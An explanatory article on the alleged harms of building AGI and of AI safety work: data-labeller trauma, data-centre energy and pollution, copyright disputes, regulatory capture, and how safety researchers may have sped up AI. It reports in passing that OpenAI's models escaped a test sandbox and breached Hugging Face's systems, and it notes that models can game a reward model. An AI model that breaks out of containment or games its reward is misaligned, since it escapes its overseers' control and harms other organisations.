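# Societal side effects of building AGI and of trying to prevent AI catastrophe

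## What are the alleged side effects, and who alleges them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A few companies are trying to build it, and a looser group of researchers, campaigners and officials, some of them employed by those companies, is trying to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Critics say that trying to build AGI already hurts people and that trying to prevent a catastrophe also does harm. They say these prevention efforts give power to a few firms, draw attention away from existing problems, lead to rules that favour large companies, speed up the race that safety advocates worry about, and spread fear.

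### What the words mean

The AI field has no agreed definition of AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, but few people noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also suggested it to a group of researchers who needed a book title. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay on the term's history, there are now four incompatible ways to measure AGI. OpenAI measures economic value, Google DeepMind measures a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic measures how much a system speeds up research, and the AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. The same model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

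That left room for Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to close the press briefing for the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. At the same briefing, Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that other specialists disputed the announcement. Most of the charges depend little on who is right, because the critics object to the effort and its products, which exist whatever they are called.

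Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example if people lost control over their future. Safety work means research, advocacy and policy aimed at preventing AI catastrophe.

Even that last definition takes a side in a dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that people in the field often describe AI safety broadly, as preventing any harm from AI, but then act as though it concerned only catastrophes from future systems. The two philosophers prefer the broad meaning because they think the narrow one marginalizes bias, privacy and economic harm, and affects which experts governments listen to when making policy. But the narrow meaning is the one in common use,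 and it is the one the critics object to.

AI ethics, by contrast, is research and advocacy centred on harms AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The difference shows up in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dwelt on injustice and tangible harm, the safety papers on anticipating what more capable systems might do. The two literatures also shared a good many worries, among them transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. (The ethics papers all came from two conferences, and the safety set left out blog posts, where much of that field's discussion happens, so the picture is a partial one.)

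Present harms are those that AI systems and the AI industry cause today. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, in categories that include unfair discrimination, leaks of private data, misinformation, fraud, emotional dependence on AI systems, worse jobs and the concentration of power. It lists the risks people have named without counting actual injuries, and it mixes present harms with future ones.

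### Two families of charge

Some charges concern harm from building AGI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had escaped from a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain them) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fried cites the disclosure as one reason worries about the pace of AI have grown louder. One company's work on a powerful product led to a break-in at another, and seeing that harm requires no theory about superintelligence.

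Other allegations concern harm from trying to prevent a catastrophe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' own public statements. The people who might lose out are paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). Presumably, the products they pay for would improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

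The two families of side effects partly overlap. Safety advocates call for testing, and OpenAI's models got out while they were being tested. Anthropic both sells frontier models and warns about them.

### Four groups of critics

AI ethics scholars mostly start with people whom AI has already hurt. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, takes the case of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track gender or race. The system can pass for safe because it has no bug and has not been hacked, and if it gives no reasons, the applicant cannot prove or even suspect discrimination. Deepak P. fears that the "safety" label will give such systems undeserved respectability. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that suffering from existing and soon-to-exist technology should come first. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting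 regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that official interest in existential risk drew governments closer to the technology industry and produced mostly voluntary measures. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI itself to ideologies with roots in eugenics.

Opponents of monopoly worry about who owns the technology. The economic worry, which Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarise and then reject in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, is that training a frontier model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little, which favours companies that are already large. More users also supply more training data, which makes a better model, which attracts more users. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust suits after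 the fact, and suggest that bias and privacy problems may come partly from the structure of the market. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, also distrusts concentrated private power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complains that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and wants the government to do the enforcing.

Start-ups, developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and modify) and libertarians object from the opposite direction. Lawyers and audits are easier for a large company to pay for, because it can spread the cost over billions in revenue. A developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies. These critics therefore suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders steer regulation to their own benefit. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments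 on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* praised the White House for recognising that overregulation may hold back useful AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science council, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sacks has also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

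Some critics inside the safety movement accept that AI may cause a catastrophe but think the companies' remedies are too weak. When Amodei published a second essay on pacing at the end of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it a step in the right direction but disagreed with much of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try hard for an international deal. A related complaint is that companies use warnings to their own advantage. The engineer Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September with a public call for a pause. According to ABC News, the labs treated it as an opportunity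 to present themselves as cautious market leaders shortly before going public.

### Critics who contradict one another

These critics often attack the same target for incompatible reasons. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they produce, so AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, 2026). Writing from the anti-monopoly side, Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

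There is less agreement about how to respond. The administration sees little need for new AI regulation, whereas Hanley and Rao propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project wants far more coordination than the companies requested.

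These charges can't simply be added up, because some of them seem to conflict. If safety talk is a cover that lets the industry carry on, it is hard to see how it also stifles innovation. Both could be true, since a rule that barely affects Google could put a start-up out of business, but anyone who makes both complaints needs to explain which rules have which effect. Remedies can also conflict, as splitting the market among more companies might ease the fear of monopoly but would increase the number of parties that have to agree before anyone can slow down.

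### Why people do safety work

People work on AI safety because they think AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Developers train AI systems towards objectives, and an objective can fail to match what its designers wanted. The mismatch is a nuisance while a system is weak or a person checks each step, but it might be impossible to correct in a system that outthinks people and acts on its own for long stretches. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, worried that humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down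 alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Many people with no commercial interest in AI share the fear. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), an essay defending the movement, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, now campaign on the danger, though the third, Yann LeCun, is not worried. Amodei was discussing the subject in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is decent evidence of sincerity, which Karpf already grants in Amodei's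 case, but weaker evidence about the risk, since nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction. If the true risk is anywhere near 10 per cent and safety work reduces it appreciably, that work could be worth doing despite some quite ugly side effects, but if the danger is as remote as Noema suggests, even much milder side effects would count heavily against it.

### Four tests for every charge

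An accusation of this kind needs an answer to each of four questions:

1. Did the harm occur?
2. Did this activity cause it?
3. Would it have happened anyway?
4. Did what the activity achieved outweigh it?

OpenAI's own models did break into Hugging Face. In the subscribers' lawsuit, the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement and that customers got less for their money. Many disputes about AI stall at this stage, when one side describes how harm could arise and the other hears a claim that it already has.

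Causation is harder to show for a charge such as distraction. If newspapers print more about extinction and less about biased software in the same year, the first may not have displaced the second, because a war or an election could have taken the space. To show displacement, a critic would need some evidence of what editors, funders or legislators would otherwise have done.

That is a question about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the activity. Frontier labs rely heavily on the argument that if one company had declined to train a dangerous model, a rival would have trained it soon afterwards. This may be true, but if the harm arrives a year early, people suffer an extra year of it and have a year less to prepare. Safety advocates face the same question, since they can claim credit for a precaution only if the companies would not have taken it anyway.

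Weighing harm against achievement requires a judgement about values as well as facts, partly because the harms and benefits fall on different people. The job applicant in Deepak P.'s example could not notice any benefit from a slightly lower chance of extinction and would not have accepted the harm in exchange for it, while the people whose lives it might save will never know who they are.

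## What does the race to build AGI cost people and places now?

Gebru and Torres's "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024, makes the fullest case against the pursuit of AGI itself. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Torres is a philosopher who spent years in one of the movements the paper attacks. The paper contains a history of ideas, a claim about engineering and a list of harms to living people, and a reader can accept any one of these without the others.

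### From eugenics to AGI

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Torres went through them at a public event with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s.
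- Singularitarianism expects an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe.
- Rationalism is a community that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism tries to do the most good possible.
- Longtermism holds that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future.

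The argument starts with the eugenics of Francis Galton, whose followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave from a second in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed it as their aim shifted from perfecting the human stock to transcending the species. The other six movements either grew out of transhumanism or share many of its members. Torres's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and later helped found longtermism.

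Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survived, citing a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. They say billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them. They also argue that the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse are a single belief. People who hold it, they say, think an AGI with the right values would solve everything and one with the wrong values would kill everyone, so either way AGI is the most important project in the world. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which extends the thesis to anti-Black racism, adds that the fear drives these people to build AGI first rather than stopping them.

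The descent from eugenics is weak evidence on its own. Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statistics the concept of correlation, and that origin doesn't discredit the concept. It would matter if the attitudes persisted, but the evidence for that is largely quotations from prominent figures. These show that some influential people have held ugly views, but not how common such views are among the thousands of engineers who build the models.

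Critics of the paper mostly object to the grouping. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that anyone can discredit an idea by putting it in an arbitrary set with some bad ones. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the label does help outsiders see what Silicon Valley's factions have in common. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it accelerated, yet both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

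Gebru and Torres concede in their paper that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to these worldviews, and at the Truthdig event Gebru said that Hinton and Bengio had not belonged to the bundle. In her account, deep-learning researchers without these commitments merged with companies like DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders had them. This narrower claim about founders and funders is more plausible, but it doesn't explain why a company like Microsoft or Amazon would want to sell AI.

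### Testing a system that has no defined purpose

The engineering claim doesn't depend on the history. To test a product, an engineer needs to know what it is for, who will use it, under what conditions, and what counts as failure. Engineers can answer these questions for a heart pacemaker but not for a system intended to do anything, so nobody can write a test that separates the uses such a system is fit for from the uses it isn't. Gebru and Torres conclude in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They apply this to products already on sale, and add that training datasets have grown so large that developers are less likely to document or understand them.

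Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that doesn't rely on eugenics in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They say developers take on "generality debt" when they use a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do, which makes that work harder later. They count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and performance that surprises people. Most papers don't define the one they use. A benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a clinic or a courtroom, because nobody established that the benchmark measured the ability needed there. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals.

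Testing can still be useful. A hospital can define its own purpose, such as summarising discharge notes, and test a general model for that. Developers can also test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons. But testers can't declare a general model safe for every use. Nobody certifies a laptop for every program it might run either, although a laptop doesn't act on its own. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, shows how a failure can fall outside what the testers had planned for. The difficulty comes from selling one tool for many jobs, which a company with no interest in AGI could also do because customers like it.

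### The people who label the data

Developers need people to label examples before a chatbot can learn what to avoid. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for a filter. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Time reported that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama said they took home between $1.46 and $3.74. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour. One worker said he lost his family because of the five months he spent doing this work.

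Sama also did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator there, a former university science teacher, who came across his friends' faces within weeks of starting. Workers formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, and *Data Workers Organizing* (Mathenge) traces it to conditions at Sama. In a lawsuit by 185 Facebook moderators, a Kenyan psychiatrist assessed 144 of them and reported in 2024 that all 144 had post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered to be assessed, so they are not a random sample, but 144 is still a large number of injured people from one office.

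Thirty former moderators are now suing Meta and Samasource, Sama's Kenyan company, for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not obey. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the legal difficulty as whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed.

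Annotators for AI companies have begun to organise too. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labelled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day and then worked a second job impersonating an AI companion in sexual chats with lonely strangers. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Its members, who often earn a few dollars a day, want better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, which also make the work harder for outsiders to study. The Data Workers' Inquiry has tried to overcome this obstacle by having 19 workers, in countries from Venezuela to Germany, research their own workplaces. Such accounts show how the work can affect a person, but not how often it does so.

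### Electricity, water and air

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with servers built for AI accounting for almost half of the increase and conventional servers for about a fifth. (Cooling and other equipment make up much of the rest.)

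Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about 800 billion more. Neither figure is large for a country the size of the United States, but each data centre takes its cooling water from one local supply, so the effect can be much greater in a dry county than nationally.

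The effect on household bills depends on whether supply keeps up with demand. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern American states, pays power stations in advance to promise to be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for 2025–26. The Pew Research Center put the resulting rise in the average household bill at about $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024 the states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. Growth in demand can make electricity cheaper when there is spare capacity, but PJM ran short of it.

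In Memphis, Tennessee, the dispute is over air pollution from a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in an area with a long history of industrial pollution. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 gas turbines on the site in aerial photographs. None had an air permit, and xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In June 2025 the law centre, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it would sue, and in July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Air tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the law centre pointed out that they left out ozone, a main ingredient of smog. The evidence for the residents' complaint about missing permits is therefore stronger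 than the evidence for any estimate of the turbines' effect on their health.

### Books, songs and pictures

Companies train generative models on people's work, usually without asking them. The first American rulings on this practice came in 2025 and depended on "fair use", an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In February a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used headnotes from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. In June another judge ruled that fair use allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought but did not cover its library of more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, a third judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to their market, but thought that such training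 would be unlawful in many other cases.

European courts also reached different conclusions. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on.

The Anthropic settlement is large, but it compensated writers for piracy and gave them no royalty on the training that the judge had allowed. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) proposes collective licensing, in which companies would pay into a common system that compensates creators for the use of their work. It also cites a study that found online job posts for writing and coding fell 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell 17 per cent after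 image generators appeared. A licence fee would offset some of that loss but wouldn't remove its cause, because a model trained only on licensed pictures would compete with illustrators just as well.

### Would it have happened without AGI?

Some of these harms have little to do with AGI. Facebook needed moderators years before ChatGPT existed, and the largest Kenyan lawsuits mainly concern social media, so critics overstate their case when they blame the AGI race for them. The labelling for ChatGPT is more closely tied to the race, but any company selling a chatbot to the public would want to filter out abuse, and would probably have used the same cheap contractors.

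Commercial motives were also enough to lead some companies to use creative work. Ross wanted a better legal search engine, and Suno and Udio, which record companies sued in 2024, generate music. But trying to build a model that can do everything does increase a company's demand for data, whereas a company making a customer service bot has no obvious need for seven million books.

The pursuit of AGI probably has its largest effect on energy use. A company that expects more computing power to lead to AGI, and expects large rewards for getting there first, has reason to build quickly and far beyond what its paying customers need. xAI said it built the first phase of its Memphis site in 122 days, and the turbines let it start without waiting for a full grid connection. A company that only wanted to sell office software could have waited for that connection. But data centres also use electricity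 to answer customers' questions, and AI companies seldom publish how much power goes to that and how much to developing the next model, so any percentage for AGI's share would be a guess.

According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies like OpenAI revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Even if AGI is mostly a sales pitch and these are the side effects of ordinary commerce, a pitch that raises money for bigger data centres has physical effects whether or not anyone believes it. And if companies founded to build AGI made the chatbot boom happen several years earlier, its side effects also came earlier because of them.

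### The promise of repayment

Defenders of the race say its benefits will far exceed these harms. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and that a death AI would have prevented had it not been delayed is "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats this as an example of how promises about a distant future are used to justify present sacrifices. Longtermist calculations can take this reasoning much further. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the accessible universe, a number so large that the 1.3 billion people now in poverty seem negligible beside it. Brennan replies that most longtermists don't act on such calculations, and that large effective altruist funders support both present and future people.

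Brennan also uses the point about sacrifice against Torres, who has called for technological innovation to slow or stop. Stopping would have victims too, including some people alive today. For most of history about half of all children died before the age of 15, and premature babies and many disabled people now depend on technology to stay alive.

The critics' better reply is that the people harmed may never be compensated. Economists sometimes use the Kaldor–Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do so. A data labeller in Nairobi with post-traumatic stress owns no shares in OpenAI. Someone living near the turbines in Boxtown may one day take a medicine that AI helped to discover, but so may people who never lived near a turbine, and nobody asked Boxtown's residents whether they accepted the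 exchange.

Large future benefits are a poor reason to leave these debts unpaid. If AGI will be worth anything like what its builders expect, decent wages, counselling, licence fees and pollution controls would cost little by comparison, and the companies could pay for them now. A company that pays may fall behind one that doesn't, but a rule that binds every competitor would remove most of that disadvantage.

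## Did people trying to make AI safe speed up its development?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. Critics say these people brought the danger closer by starting the companies, finding the money and inventing methods that made chatbots worth buying. The historical record supports much of this, but most of the argument depends on how long AI would have taken without them, which is much less clear.

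### How fear of DeepMind produced OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when hardly any investors would fund AI research with no product in sight. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans. According to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, already writing about the dangers of superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel invested about $2.25 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about human extinction, invested later. Tallinn said in a reply to the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

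Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel may have mattered a lot, since according to Mallaby nobody else was willing to back an AI start-up at the time. But Business Insider recounts that Hassabis told reporters he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and had even planned an opening remark about bishops and knights because Thiel loved chess. Someone that determined might have got the meeting without Yudkowsky.

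Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, after Elon Musk had tried and failed to buy it. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team so that nobody would need to rush. According to the LessWrong forum's *Book review* of the same history, that hope ended when Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then backed a competitor.

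That competitor was OpenAI. Musk testified in April 2026 that it began with Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026), but the exhibits are still the best record of what the founders were thinking. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In November Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't. By OpenAI's count, he gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave it over $90 million (Fortune, 2024).

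By 2017, OpenAI's plan for safety was to lead the field. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that to build safe AGI the organisation needed to have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2016, a correspondent had warned Elon Musk, one of the founders, that sharing AI openly might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to its goal.

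In the same year as Sutskever's list, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had made AI risk one of its main causes. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. The grant was about a third of what OpenAI raised from donors other than Musk, but small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. If the grant sped up AI, it was probably mainly by making OpenAI a respectable place to work for people worried about AI risk.

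OpenAI's founders were motivated by more than fear. Musk had wanted to own DeepMind, and might have started a rival regardless of what Page said at a party. Still, *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) describes court evidence that Altman texted Musk in 2023 to say he doubted OpenAI would have happened without him. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, because in Mallaby's own account Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons that had little to do with China, the usual explanation for it.

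### How human feedback made chatbots saleable

Safety researchers also developed a technique that helped turn language models into products. They wanted AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down precisely. For example, it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, though most people can recognize one. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do one from about 900 of these judgements, which took less than an hour to give.

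The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a chatbot it works like this:

1. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The model picks up facts and grammar, but it may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online.
2. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
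3. The model generates several answers to each request, and contractors rank them. From the rankings the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). With equal scores the probability is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 2 points it is about 88 per cent.
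4. The first model answers new requests, and the developers adjust it towards answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from the model they had after step 2, because otherwise it tends to find answers that fool the reward model and please nobody.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Applying the method to the full-sized GPT-3 took less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train it originally, so it was a very cheap way for a company to improve its product. ChatGPT, released that November, used almost the same method. Two weeks earlier, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints that it made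 things up. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was polite, did what people asked and usually refused the worst requests.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was the simplest plausible way to get a model to do what people want, and that researchers needed to try it before they could study harder cases, such as tasks that people can't judge. He also thought it had mattered little to companies' profits so far, because imitation alone, as in step 2, worked nearly as well. And the more commercially important RLHF became, he argued, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it.

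Christiano also argued that a delay could have created what AI researchers call an overhang. If AI companies had left language models alone for five years, chips would have kept improving. Whoever finally developed them would have had far more computing power, and progress might then have been sudden. He guessed that this effect outweighed the benefit of the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

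Remmelt Ellen, a longtime organiser in the AI safety community and a persistent critic of Anthropic, rejects this. Ellen argues that using spare chips prompts companies to make more, rather than exhausting a fixed supply. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, for example, and Nvidia increased production to fill them. This seems right for the years after ChatGPT, when AI became the main reason to build such chips, but it is less convincing for 2017, when OpenAI was a tiny customer.

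Ellen also argues that RLHF made GPT models commercially usable, and that any company first to market would have tuned its models for much the same superficial safety, because customers and governments would have demanded it. If the second point is right, safety researchers lose much of the credit for making the models safer, along with some of the blame for speeding up development. Critics who still blame them need to estimate how much sooner RLHF arrived because of their work. It might be only a year or two, since the ingredients were well known.

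### The models that the safety team scaled up

The stronger charge is that safety researchers sped up AI development by scaling up language models. Dario Amodei ran safety teams at OpenAI, and the journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so that human feedback could be used to teach AI more than how to do a backflip. His researchers joined Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, and trained larger and larger versions. In April 2019 a few of them flew to Seattle to demonstrate an improved GPT-2 to Bill Gates. He was the last important sceptic of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the demonstration impressed him enough for the deal to go ahead.

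Amodei then argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but delay the release, to gain time to make the model safe. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer, when people still called a few dozen chips large-scale. Others at the company wanted to scale up more gradually. In January 2020 his group published its "scaling laws", which showed that a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers add data, parameters and computing power. The group estimated that ten times the computing power cut the error by about 11 per cent. Any competitor could now estimate how much a bigger computing budget would improve its models.

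The extra time never came. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and DeepMind moved more resources into language models. Hao concludes that no company in Silicon Valley or China spent unlimited money on scaling until ChatGPT showed that people would pay. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI.

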